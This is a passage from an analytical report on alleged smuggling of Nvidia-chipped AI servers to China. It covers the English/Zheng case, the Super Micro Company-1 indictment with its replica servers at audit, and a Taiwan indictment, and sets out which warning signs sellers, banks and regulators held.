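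The argument looks weak as a legal defense. The alleged exports took place in 2025, before the policy changed, and H200s needed a license for China before and after the change. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis told CyberScoop that prosecutors still have to enforce the law as it stood at the time. But the policy change may make it harder to persuade a jury that the shipments gravely threatened national security.

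The new policy makes a hidden Chinese buyer of H200s a little more suspicious to a seller, because the buyer can now ask for a license openly. But applications can be slow or fail, so some buyers will still have a reason to hide.

### Case record

| Signal | Kind | Who held it | Earliest date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company had done no business before its first GPU order | Customer | Lenovo, if it asked for accounts or references | October 2024 | Local press report after the guilty plea |
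| Office suite was vacant | Customer | Lenovo, if it visited | Not public | Local press report after the guilty plea |
| New customer ordered $10.8 million of baseboards, then $55.6 million more | Customer | Lenovo | October 2024 | Court documents, as reported in the press |
| Hsu named false end users in the United States and Thailand | Customer | Lenovo, if it contacted them | October 2024 | Court documents, as reported in the press |
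| Goods for a supposed American end user went to Singapore | Customer and shipment | Lenovo held the end user's name; the carrier knew the route | November 2024 | Court documents, as reported in the press |
| Hong Kong logistics company sent $1.5 million, which went to Lenovo two days later | Payment | Hao Global's bank | January 2025; too late for the first order | Court documents, as reported in the press |
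| "Adapters" went to an air freight facility with no export classification | Shipment | New York shipping company; US government | 12 March 2025 | Complaint against Gong, unproven |
| 23 "adapters" filled three pallets | Shipment | New York shipping company | March 2025 | Complaint against Gong; agents inferred that they were GPUs |
| Orders left out the contents of boxes marked Nvidia | Shipment | Warehouse operator | By 10 May 2025 | Complaint against Gong, unproven |
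| Papers described 85 GPUs as two different products | Shipment | Freight forwarder | By 6 June 2025 | Complaint against Yuan, unproven |

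## Thailand: an alleged plan to buy servers from a California company

Tommy Shad English, who runs an IT distributor in Georgia, allegedly tried in 2023 and 2024 to buy AI servers from a California company for customers in Thailand. Prosecutors say that English and two partners planned to send the servers on to China, but nothing shipped. Federal agents stopped some of the exports in the Tampa and Houston cases, but in this case the sellers' own checks seem to have stopped at least the first order.

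### Three men charged by complaint

English's alleged partners are Matthew Kelly, a marketing executive from New York, and Stanley Yi Zheng, who runs a company in Hong Kong. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, agents arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and Kelly and English surrendered three days later. All three face charges of conspiring to smuggle goods and break the export controls.

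The charges are criminal complaints, which an agent swears before a judge to justify an arrest, though some news reports call them an indictment. A grand jury normally has to indict before a case this serious goes to trial. In May, Gerut (2026) wrote in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that the government had until June to decide on formal charges. There is no public report of an indictment, a plea or a dismissal since then, and the allegations are unproven. At last report, Zheng was in custody without bail.

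Prosecutors don't name the companies involved. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* identifies the server maker as probably Super Micro, because a purchase order in the complaint lists one of its models, the SYS-821GE-TNHR. The chipmaker is Nvidia, which has said publicly that the men failed its checks. Prosecutors have charged neither company.

### What the $170 million and the $62 million count

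In October 2023, English allegedly placed the first order, for 750 servers costing about $170 million. Of these, 600 contained a restricted chip, which Information Age's *Trio arrested over Nvidia AI chip smuggling plot* identifies as the H100. The servers were supposedly for a company in Thailand, where they could lawfully be shipped without a license.

The smaller figure comes from a purchase order dated 29 December 2023 for 232 servers totaling $61,788,560. Information Age treats this as a separate order, while CRN describes it as the same deal that English first raised in October.

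The prices fit CRN's version. The purchase order works out to exactly $266,330 per server. At that price, the 600 restricted servers would cost about $160 million. That leaves about $10 million for the other 150, or $68,000 each, which is believable for servers without top-end GPUs. So the December document probably covered a first installment of the October order, and adding the two figures would count some servers twice.

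Prosecutors say English sought 500 servers in the next attempt, in April 2024, but CRN says 500 H100s, which would fill only 63 servers. At the December price, 500 servers would cost about $133 million, compared with about $17 million for 63.

| Date | Quantity | Value | Named end user | Certificate | Deposit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 750 servers, 600 with restricted chips | About $170 million | A company in Thailand | Servers not going to China or similarly restricted countries | More than $20 million, paid in January 2024 | Put on hold; deposit refunded |
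| 29 December 2023 | 232 servers, probably part of the October order | $61.8 million | Apparently the same company | Probably the October one | Probably the same deposit | Same as above |
| April 2024 | 500 servers, or 500 H100s | Not public | A second company in Thailand | Thai company is the end user | None reported | Not completed |

### What English signed

English allegedly signed both certificates on behalf of companies in Thailand. A smuggler could sign them as easily as Hsu's acknowledgment in Houston or the allegedly false end-user statement that Super Micro received from Luxuriate Your Life.

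The certificate was still useful because it committed English to an account that somebody could check. To run 600 servers with eight GPUs each, the Thai company would have needed about 6 megawatts of power before cooling, and it should have had staff who knew about the order.

### The question that stopped the first order

In January 2024, while emailing Super Micro about an upcoming compliance review, English asked the company to add Zheng and Kelly to the thread. Super Micro replied on 26 January that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" nobody from the Thai company was on the emails. It added that US companies could not sell to businesses with headquarters in China.

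That was too broad a description of US trade law, but it was roughly right for advanced chips. The rule on Chinese-owned buyers outside China was only ten weeks old, and somebody at Super Micro seems to have known about it. Zheng's company wasn't the named buyer, though, and a Hong Kong businessperson can lawfully help arrange a sale in Thailand. The email was a reason to ask why Zheng was involved, especially since the company supposedly sold fitness gadgets. English's answer is not public.

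The Thai company's absence may be the better warning sign. Resellers often handle purchases for their customers, so a customer's absence would mean little in a small order. It is much stranger for a company that is supposedly spending $170 million and facing a compliance review that could block its servers.

Nvidia did its own review in early February and could not verify the end user in Thailand. CRN reports that suspicions among Nvidia's staff led Super Micro to put the order on hold and return the deposit. The sale was probably stopped by the simplest question, whether the Thai company would confirm that it was going to use the servers. How Nvidia asked is not public. It would be useful to know whether the company didn't exist, didn't answer, or gave an answer that Nvidia didn't believe.

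Nvidia could block the sale without finding out that the servers were going to China, as long as it treated an unconfirmed buyer as a reason not to sell. This standard is hard on honest customers who are slow to answer or bad at paperwork. Applying it probably cost Nvidia little money in early 2024, when GPUs were so scarce that another customer would have bought the same chips. A company with unsold stock might be more patient with a buyer it can't reach.

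English's request to add Zheng looks like a careless mistake, and a check that relies on such mistakes won't catch many people. But CRN says the order needed Nvidia's vetting, so it might have failed even if Zheng had stayed off the thread.

However, BIS received a tip about English's company at almost the same time, in late January. If agents contacted Nvidia or Super Micro before the February review, the companies may have had help, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

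### How far the check can be trusted

Nvidia told CRN that the complaint showed its "due diligence process works well". The process worked on this order, but one refusal doesn't show how many similar orders got through. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*, Chinese invoice records show that the Chinese company Sharetronic sold 276 servers of the same Super Micro model to a subsidiary in Shenzhen. Those servers reached China, but nothing links them to English, Kelly or Zheng.

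Confirming the end user also fails if a real company is willing to lie. Hawkins and Lindberg report in *US said to suspect Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* that US officials suspect a company central to Thailand's national AI effort of helping to smuggle Super Micro servers. Such a company could probably prove that it exists, so it would be hard to reject on that ground.

### The same middleman with a new customer

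About two months after the first order collapsed, English allegedly went back to Super Micro on behalf of a different Thai company. Prosecutors say only that this deal was also unsuccessful. Nvidia's statement that the men failed its checks "despite several efforts" suggests that Nvidia may have blocked this deal too, but it's not clear which question stopped it, or whether any questions were needed.

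By April, Super Micro had good reason in its own files to be suspicious, because the same person who had recently failed to produce a verifiable customer in Thailand was now offering another one there. There could be an innocent explanation, since a distributor may have several customers in one country and lose one sale through no fault of its own. But a careful seller would want to speak to the new customer before doing anything else.

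A search for the new end user's name would have found nothing, because only the middleman was the same. A seller that records refused orders therefore needs to keep the names of everyone involved, including people copied on emails. After the first failure, Super Micro seems to have let English get at least as far as signing a second certificate.

### Messages found two years later

Much of the most striking evidence comes from Kelly's phone, which agents detained on 13 February 2026, when Kelly landed at Newark airport on a flight from Rome. Both orders had fallen through almost two years earlier, so no risk score could have used the phone's contents.

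The messages include a group chat called "GPU Partnership". In June 2023 Kelly wrote that "they" needed more details about English's company, its customers and its revenue. English replied, "I fake these weeks ago." The following month Zheng sent the group Chinese prices for Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Three individuals charged with attempting to break US sanctions on AI chips* (2026) lists the A100, A800, H100 and H800 among those chips.

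In March 2024, between the two orders, Kelly drafted a message to find new partners, including companies willing to act as a "pass through" for customers in China. Zheng told Kelly to remove every mention of China. If the messages are genuine, the men did not stop after the failed order.

In a message reported by CRN, English asked for a written assurance that nothing illegal was going on and worried about losing a partnership with the server maker. The defense could present this as the caution of someone who believed the deal was lawful, while prosecutors could respond that English already suspected it wasn't.

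The sellers could have refused the sale without any of this, because their own records already included the emails, the certificate and the failed attempt to confirm the buyer by early February 2024.

### Who hears about a refused order

A buyer refused by one seller can still try another. English could have taken the second Thai company to Dell or Lenovo, and neither would necessarily have known about the first order. A shared list of refused buyers would help, but it could also shut an honest company out of the whole market because one seller couldn't reach its office. Each entry would at least have to give the reason for the refusal, since an unconfirmed end user is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a forged certificate.

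Nvidia is in a better position than any server maker to pass on a warning, because all server makers need its chips. If Nvidia vets a large order from one server maker, it can recognize the same middleman in an order from another. It is not publicly known whether Nvidia kept a record of middlemen in 2024.

In November 2026 Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report. Dell and Super Micro then told buyers there that Nvidia would block their orders. Nvidia can therefore send one instruction to several sellers at once, but it applied this one to whole countries, which stops lawful buyers along with any smugglers. A warning about a particular middleman would do much less damage if it turned out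 to be wrong.

The government could also connect orders placed with different sellers, if it heard about them. The tip that BIS received in January 2024 was an anonymous email with screenshots of messages between English, Zheng and others. According to Information Age, the tipster seemed to live abroad and admitted taking part in the scheme before leaving it. The government was lucky to get this tip, which is little evidence of whether the sellers' warning signs reached the authorities.

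The published accounts disagree about whether the sellers reported anything. *'Do Not Mention China'* (Lucas, 2026) says the complaint credits Nvidia and Super Micro with alerting law enforcement, while CRN, which obtained a copy of the complaint, says the case began with the anonymous email. Both could be true if the companies came forward later. It is also unclear whether either company had a legal duty to report an order it had refused. Banks must report suspected evasion, but they may never learn why a sale fell through.

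English's bank did have a record of the refusal's effect, because more than $20 million went to Super Micro in January 2024 and later came back. A refund is only mildly suspicious, since buyers cancel large orders for ordinary reasons, but it gave the bank a good opportunity to ask English what had happened. The bank could also have asked where a distributor had found $20 million, which is not public either. Information Age reports that an account linked to the scheme paid for restaurant meals, a gym membership and $5,662.80 of jewelry in December 2023. Those purchases would be unremarkable for a small business owner, but much odder if the same account sent the deposit to Super Micro a month later.

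A new license requirement for Thailand took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Scandal Highlights Geopolitical Battle Over AI and Chip Exports* (2026), so the government now sees each order for the country. If English tried the same thing today, two sellers would have to apply to the same agency, which could notice the repeated name. But a buyer who named an American end user, as Hao Global did in its first order, would still avoid the application.

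### Case record

| Signal | Kind | Who held it | Earliest date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middleman signed the certificate for a Thai company's $170 million order | Customer | Super Micro | October 2023 | Complaint, unproven |
| Nobody from the Thai company was on emails about its order | Customer | Super Micro | By 26 January 2024 | Complaint, unproven |
| Hong Kong company that supposedly sold fitness gadgets was involved in a server order | Customer | Super Micro | By 26 January 2024 | Complaint, as reported in the press |
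| Former participant sent BIS screenshots of emails about the deal | Customer | US government | Late January 2024 | Complaint, as reported in the press |
| Nvidia could not verify the end user | Customer | Nvidia; Super Micro | Early February 2024 | Complaint, unproven |
| Deposit of more than $20 million went to Super Micro and came back | Payment | English's bank; Super Micro | January 2024; refund date not public | Complaint, as reported in the press |
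| Same middleman returned with a different Thai customer | Customer | Super Micro | April 2024 | Complaint, unproven |

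## Super Micro: $2.5 billion of servers sold to one buyer

In February 2024, Super Micro put English's order on hold because Nvidia could not verify the Thai customer. Another Southeast Asian company began buying Super Micro servers for hidden customers in China that same year, according to a federal indictment unsealed on 19 March 2026. The company, which the indictment calls Company-1, had bought about $2.5 billion worth by the end of 2025. The indictment also accuses one of Super Micro's founders of conspiring with it.

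Super Micro's compliance team, which checks that sales follow export law, also had doubts about Company-1. It held up shipments and ordered audits. Prosecutors say people inside Super Micro helped the buyer get past these checks.

### One guilty plea, one denial and one fugitive

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw as a co-founder, director and senior vice president of Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang as general manager of its Taiwan office. Super Micro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) calls Chang a sales manager. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor and broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". All three are charged with conspiring to break the export law, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and with conspiring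 to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States, which carry up to five years each.

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea covers the three counts in the March indictment and a fourth, conspiracy to obstruct justice, which prosecutors added later. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) dates the plea agreement to 12 November, which may only be when the court released it. The agreement requires Sun to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Sun is under home detention in New York, and the court has set sentencing for 8 September 2027.

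Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026 (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). The trial was originally due to start on 2 November, according to Börse Express' *Super Micro Computer Aktie* (2026). The court moved it to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). EconoTimes more recently gave 3 May 2027 as Liaw's next court date without calling it the trial, so the trial may have been postponed again.

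Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors say Chang lives in Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States.

Sun's guilty plea makes some of the evidence in this case firmer than in most of the others. But published accounts don't specify which details of the indictment Sun accepted, and the plea does not prove the charges against Liaw or Chang.

### Orders that began with the seller

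Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives at Company-1 to place the orders. This is nearly the reverse of a normal sale, in which the customer decides what it needs and then asks for a price. Company-1 then ordered the servers in its own name, they say, with false papers showing that it was the end user. The Washington Times (2026) lists B200s, H100s and H200s among the chips involved.

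Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan. From there they went to Company-1, which allegedly used a logistics company to repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

Calling the end user probably stopped English's order, but it would have been little use here. Company-1 was a real customer whose executives were allegedly part of the plan, so they would have confirmed whatever was in the paperwork.

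The stop in Taiwan may also have hidden the buyer from the US government. An export filing should give the final destination if the exporter knows it, but a filing for a transfer between two Super Micro sites might have listed only Taiwan. The onward flight to Company-1 would then have appeared only in foreign customs records. The filings are not public, so they may have named Company-1.

The payments probably looked normal too. They passed through financial institutions in New York, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarizes the indictment. If Company-1 paid for its own orders, the payer, the buyer and the declared end user all matched, unlike in the ALX case. To notice a problem, a bank would have needed to ask where Company-1 got $2.5 billion. Company-1's own bank was best placed to ask, but no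 published account traces the money back past Company-1.

### A top-15 customer and a small data center

Company-1 eventually became one of Super Micro's 15 largest buyers, according to *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026). Prosecutors say about $510 million worth of its servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That is a fifth of the two-year total in roughly three weeks, a period in which purchases at an even pace would have come to about $72 million.

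Those servers moved on to China in the same three weeks, but it isn't entirely clear whether Super Micro also sold them then. If it did, they made up about 9% of the $5.8 billion in sales it reported for the whole quarter. Somebody in its finance department must have noticed a customer of that size.

Lawful buyers in Southeast Asia also had good reason to get their servers quickly, though, because the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025 and exempted no country in the region. A surge in the weeks before that date is therefore weaker evidence than the same surge would have been a year earlier.

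Electricity use is a better comparison. At the $281,000 per server that Earthmade allegedly paid, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers, which would need about 18 megawatts before cooling. The full $2.5 billion would buy about 8,900 servers, which would need almost 90 megawatts. Servers with B200s cost more but draw more power, so a different mix of chips would not change the power estimates much.

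Prosecutors have not named Company-1. Hawkins and Lindberg, citing people familiar with the matter, report that it is based in Bangkok. The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identifies the suspected company as OBON. Reuters could not immediately reach OBON for comment. The same sources called Alibaba one of several end customers in China. Alibaba denies any involvement and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers.

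In May 2024 OBON announced that it would put Nvidia servers in a small data center in Bangkok to help launch Siam AI, a separate company founded four months earlier. A small data center in a city usually has a few megawatts of power at most. If OBON is Company-1, anyone at Super Micro could have compared the announcement with the orders.

The comparison would have been suspicious but inconclusive. Siam AI became Thailand's national champion in cloud computing, and a national AI project is a believable reason for buying a lot of GPUs quickly. Such a project would also rent space in other data centers. Super Micro needed to know which data centers, and the allegedly false leases suggest that its compliance team did ask.

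### What each office could see, and when

Published accounts give few exact dates for the orders and internal approvals. The table puts together what they do give.

| Date | Alleged event | Super Micro's compliance team could see | Auditors could see | Commerce Department could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Conspiracy begins | Nothing known | No audit known | Nothing known |
| 2024 | Company-1 begins large orders | Orders, and papers naming Company-1 as end user | No audit known | Export filings, perhaps showing only Taiwan |
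| 2024 or 2025 | Compliance team holds shipments and starts audits; Liaw and Chang try to remove the holds | Its own holds, the growth in orders and at least some of the pressure to release them | Leases for data center space, allegedly false | Nothing known |
| Late April to mid-May 2025 | $510 million of servers go to China | Super Micro's sales and deliveries to Company-1 | No audit known | Export filings, perhaps showing only Taiwan |
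| August 2025 | Audit records 2,107 servers | The audit result | Non-working replicas | Nothing known |
| Date unclear | BIS freezes shipments to Company-1 | The freeze | Not applicable | Whatever prompted the freeze |
| 18 December 2025 | Cameras record Sun and a broker preparing replicas | Nothing known | Not applicable | Nothing yet |
| About 19 December 2025 | Commerce officer inspects the servers | Not public | Not applicable | Replicas, and false answers from Sun |

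The holds were Super Micro's best chance to stop a shipment before it left, because the goods stayed in place until someone answered the compliance team's questions. According to the indictment, Chang helped provide the answers. Chang allegedly helped produce the false leases, worked with Company-1's executives to manage what auditors could see, and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. DigiTimes reports that the auditor was chosen to avoid scrutiny of the data centers where the servers were supposed to be.

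Calling the data centers could have shown whether the leases were real, provided the caller looked up the phone numbers independently, since a forged lease can list a false number. It is not publicly known whether anyone at Super Micro called.

The pressure to release the goods was also a possible warning sign. Salespeople often complain about held orders, so a complaint from Chang alone would have meant little. It is less common for a director to step in repeatedly for one foreign customer. The compliance team had evidence of this in its own email if Liaw did so openly, but it may have seen only the usual complaints if Liaw worked through other people.

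### The August 2025 audit

Prosecutors say that by August the real servers had gone to China and Company-1 had thousands of non-working replicas ready for Super Micro's auditors. The Justice Department published photographs of some of the replicas in a warehouse that Company-1 rented. EconoTimes reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers.

Not everyone responsible for that number probably saw the machines, although its exactness suggests careful work. According to EconoTimes, one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. Super Micro could have found this out by asking who had counted the servers and for proof that those people had been in the building.

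The count would also have left most of the purchases unexplained. At Earthmade's price, 2,107 servers would be worth about $590 million, less than a quarter of what Company-1 bought. The audit may have covered only some of the orders, perhaps the ones from that spring, in which case a satisfactory result was no evidence about the other servers.

Finding the servers in a warehouse should have worried Super Micro even if they had been real. AI servers lose value quickly and earn nothing in storage. At a rental price of $2 per GPU per hour, which was fairly typical for an H100 in 2025, 2,107 eight-GPU servers could earn about $800,000 a day. Some lawful buyers stored GPUs that year because their data centers were late. Such a buyer should be able to name the unfinished data center and say when it will open.

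The Justice Department's wording doesn't make clear whether Company-1 rented the warehouse specifically for the audit. If it did, Super Micro could also have checked the date of the lease, because servers delivered in May can't have been stored in June in a building that the buyer didn't rent until August.

### Why counting servers proves so little

Counting the boxes in a warehouse doesn't show whether the servers are inside. Checking serial numbers on labels doesn't prove it either, because the buyer has the numbers from the delivery papers and could copy them onto new labels while the servers are in another country.

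Starting up a machine is a much better test, because a replica would fail all of the following checks. A server's small management computer runs as soon as the server has power and can report a serial number stored in the electronics, which Super Micro could compare with its production records. With the whole server running, an auditor could also read the GPUs' serial numbers and give the GPUs a calculation that only powerful chips can finish quickly. GPUs from the H100 onward can also sign a message with a secret key built into the chip, and Nvidia can verify the signature.

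An auditor would not need to start all 2,107 machines. If a share *f* of them are fake or missing and the auditor picks *n* serial numbers at random, the chance of finding at least one problem is roughly 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If every machine is a replica, one test is enough. If one in ten is, ten tests have about a 65% chance of finding one, and 29 tests have about a 95% chance. This works only if the auditor picks the machines, because the buyer could keep a few real servers and pick only those.

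An auditor could test a handful of servers in a warehouse, though it would be inconvenient. Testing them in a working data center would be easy, and the auditor could also ask for the electricity bill, which comes from a utility with no stake in the sale. At full load, 2,107 servers would use about 21 megawatts.

These tests show only where a machine is on one day, and the buyer could move it the next week. Repeated checks over the internet would help, since a GPU that can sign a message can do so every day. The tests also don't reveal who is using the server, so they would miss a customer in China renting a machine in Bangkok remotely. Like any inspection after delivery, they can only protect later orders.

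### The freeze and the Commerce inspection

Quartz (2026) reports that BIS ordered a freeze on all shipments to the buyer within days of one defendant steering the audit toward a reviewer likely to approve the shipments. BIS had not lifted the freeze when prosecutors filed the indictment in March 2026.

It is not clear which audit this was. If it was the August audit, BIS stopped the shipments just when Super Micro's files contained a reassuring count. If it was an earlier one, the freeze may explain why the spring deliveries ended in mid-May and why Company-1 wanted to pass an audit so badly. Knowing what prompted BIS to act would be very useful, because it may have been the only warning from outside Super Micro that worked. It could have been an informant, a bank's report or something in the export filings.

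On 19 December 2025 the Commerce Department carried out its own inspection, known as a post-shipment verification. The day before, warehouse cameras recorded Sun and a broker preparing the replicas, some of which Super Micro's auditors had seen. According to EconoTimes, Sun then answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

The inspector had one advantage over Super Micro's auditors because neither Liaw nor Chang could choose who came. But the defendants knew about the visit early enough to prepare. Unannounced visits are harder to arrange abroad because US officials usually need the host government's cooperation. Choosing the machines to test without advance notice would be easier and have much the same effect.

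Other people could have noticed something suspicious. The defendants allegedly organized an on-site team to set up thousands of replica servers and arranged the team's meals, according to Fortune (2026). The warehouse's owner might have wondered about this but had no particular reason to call the US government, and the real servers had left long before.

### What Super Micro says

Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. On the day of the arrests, Super Micro put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. It said their alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with investigators. Liaw resigned from the board the next day. Charles Liang, the chief executive, who founded the company with Liaw, wrote to stakeholders that Super Micro had been a victim of deception. In August 2026 the company said that its current senior leaders had not known about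 the scheme, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported that Nvidia responded in March by stressing strict compliance with export law.

Two independent directors are running an investigation with an outside law firm and forensic accountants. Super Micro is separately reviewing its trade compliance program. No findings from either are public.

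Some shareholders doubt that so few people knew. They claim in a lawsuit that a former chief growth officer must have known about illegal sales, according to Morales' *Supermicro sued by shareholders over claims Nvidia executive’s wife knew* (2026). The claim is unproven, and the executive is not a defendant in the criminal case. In a separate case, Taiwanese prosecutors have charged two Super Micro employees, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan Charges 9 Over Illegal AI Server Exports to China* (2026).

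Gerut notes that Super Micro had pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting equipment to Iran. In 2024, after the company's auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned, the board ordered a review that included 11 export transactions the auditor had pointed out. The review found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls or knew that its products might be diverted.

The review asked whether the 11 shipments were legal when they left. At the time, a company could legally ship a server to a buyer in Thailand without a license, so a diverted shipment would also have looked legal if its papers falsely named the buyer as the end user. It is not public whether any of the 11 went to Company-1.

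### How far insiders can defeat a seller's own score

If Super Micro had calculated a risk score for every customer from its own files, Company-1's rapid growth would have raised its score. The end-user papers, data center leases and completed audit would then have lowered it, and prosecutors say the defendants helped to fake or arrange all three. A low score could have done harm, because an employee who still had doubts would have had to argue against it.

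Insiders have less control over records that the company needs for other purposes. Chang could allegedly help with a false lease, but an understated count of Company-1's orders would not have matched the invoices. Delivery dates and the serial numbers of shipped machines are also hard to change without someone noticing. A better risk score would go up based on those records, and a document from the buyer or its salesperson would lower it only after someone independent had confirmed the document. Company-1's orders would then have counted against it until a data center confirmed that it had enough power for the servers.

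Repair requests might be the most useful internal record. GPUs fail often when they run around the clock. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reports 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. If each of the 2,107 servers in the audit had eight GPUs, together they would have held almost the same number. A customer running that many should regularly return parts and ask for help. If Super Micro had heard almost nothing from Company-1, that would have been a reason to visit before filling the next order. Company-1's support history is not public, and its alleged Chinese customers could have sent their requests through Company-1 or done the repairs themselves.

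A well-designed score is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. A compliance officer at Super Micro who wanted to stop sales to Company-1, one of its largest customers, would have been opposing a founder and director. According to Gerut, the new chief compliance officer reports to the general counsel, who reports to Liang. Sending high scores directly to the independent directors would make it harder for one executive to suppress them, though Liaw, as a director, might still have heard about them and had some influence.

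A separate score kept by someone outside the seller would be an improvement only if at least some of its information also came from outside the seller. BIS could base a score on export filings, bank reports and its own inspections, none of which Liaw controlled. Nvidia could also keep one, but if it relied on Super Micro to identify the end user, the false papers would have misled both companies.

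### Case record

| Signal | Kind | Who held it | Earliest date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-1 grew into a top-15 customer | Customer | Super Micro | 2024 or 2025 | Indictment, as reported in the press |
| Orders needed far more power than a small data center has | Customer | Super Micro, if it compared them | May 2024, if Company-1 is OBON | Inferred from press reports |
| Leases overstated Company-1's data center space | Customer | Super Micro, if it called the data centers | Not public | Indictment, unproven |
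| Senior insiders tried to remove holds on shipments | Customer | Super Micro's compliance team, at least in part | 2024 or 2025 | Indictment, unproven |
| $510 million of servers went to China in about three weeks | Shipment | Super Micro, for any sales and deliveries in those weeks | Late April 2025 | Indictment, unproven |
| Servers were supposedly sitting in a rented warehouse | Shipment | Super Micro's auditors | August 2025; too late for the spring shipments | Indictment, unproven |
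| An auditor was away, staying with a buyer | Customer | Super Micro, if it asked | August 2025; too late for the spring shipments | Indictment, as reported in the press |
| BIS froze shipments to Company-1 | Customer | BIS; Super Micro | Not public | Indictment, as reported in the press |
| Servers shown to a Commerce officer did not work | Shipment | Commerce Department, if it tested one | December 2025; too late for those servers | Indictment; Sun has pleaded guilty |

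## Taiwan: charges against an Nvidia manager and eight others

Prosecutors in Taiwan say a manager at Nvidia helped a buyer get past the checks. On 24 August 2026 the prosecutors' office in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, indicted nine people, eight of them over an order for 130 Super Micro servers with B300 chips. Prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached buyers in China, and officials seized the other 56 before they left Taiwan.

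All 130 servers had the same declared end user, so comparing the shipments that passed with the one that failed could show which customs signals work. Most of the details needed for that comparison are not public.

### Nine defendants and the checks they could influence

Prosecutors gave only surnames. The roles below come from Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), which counts the ninth defendant, Ho, separately.

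| Defendant | Role | Record or check within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chang | Manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office | Nvidia's approval of the order |
| Lin | Sales manager, Super Micro Taiwan | Super Micro's file on the order |
| Wang | Sales manager, Super Micro Taiwan | Allegedly learned of the resale and took a share |
| Lu | Chief executive of Albatron, a Super Micro distributor | The order and the payments for it |
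| Tsai | Project manager at Chief Telecom, a data center company | Available power and space |
| Yu | Head of a customs clearance company | Export declarations |
| Another Wang | Head of Long Wins, a trading company | Allegedly found a Chinese buyer |
| Chen | President of Flying Tiger Technology, the declared end user | End-user statements |
| Ho | Head of Quintai Electronics | Allegedly issued false invoices to Albatron |

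The person who actually ran Flying Tiger, also surnamed Chen, is wanted and was not indicted with the others. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), summarizing the Financial Times, calls the case the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over alleged illegal exports.

In the earlier cases, a phone call to the data center or a question from the forwarder might have exposed the buyer. In this case, a seller who called Chief Telecom might have reached Tsai, and Yu's company might have cleared the goods through customs. A useful check had to come from someone outside the group, though that person could have worked for the same companies.

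### Why the charges are breach of trust and forgery

Breaking US chip controls is not a crime in Taiwan, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026), so prosecutors relied on other laws. They charged eight defendants with breach of trust and forgery. Breach of trust applies to people who manage someone else's affairs and cause a loss by betraying that duty. Defendants who didn't work for Nvidia or Super Micro were presumably charged as accomplices.

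Taiwan has its own export controls, and violating them can lead to prosecution. GIGAIPC, a subsidiary of the computer maker Gigabyte, faced a criminal case under the Foreign Trade Act over strategic high-tech goods, a category the government controls. A lower court ruled in January 2023, both sides appealed, and the Taiwan High Court (臺灣高等法院) dismissed the appeals. News accounts of the Keelung indictment mention no charge under the Foreign Trade Act and do not explain why.

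The choice of charges affects which records matter in court. To prove breach of trust, prosecutors need the companies' rules, the emails asking for approval and evidence of what the employees knew, but they don't need to establish whether each server required a US license. According to *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人* (王, 2026), investigators searched Super Micro's Taiwan headquarters, Albatron and Chief Telecom in June 2026. These companies would hold records of the order and the inspection.

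The Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網's *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人* reports that the group forged customs documents, so prosecutors must also have looked at some shipping papers. But the published accounts describe the approval of the order in some detail and hardly describe the customs papers.

### What Nvidia and Super Micro had on file

The sellers' rules were stricter than in any of the earlier cases. Buyers of B300 servers had to be on an Nvidia whitelist, name the end user and promise not to resell. For orders of eight or more servers, staff from both companies also had to inspect the site.

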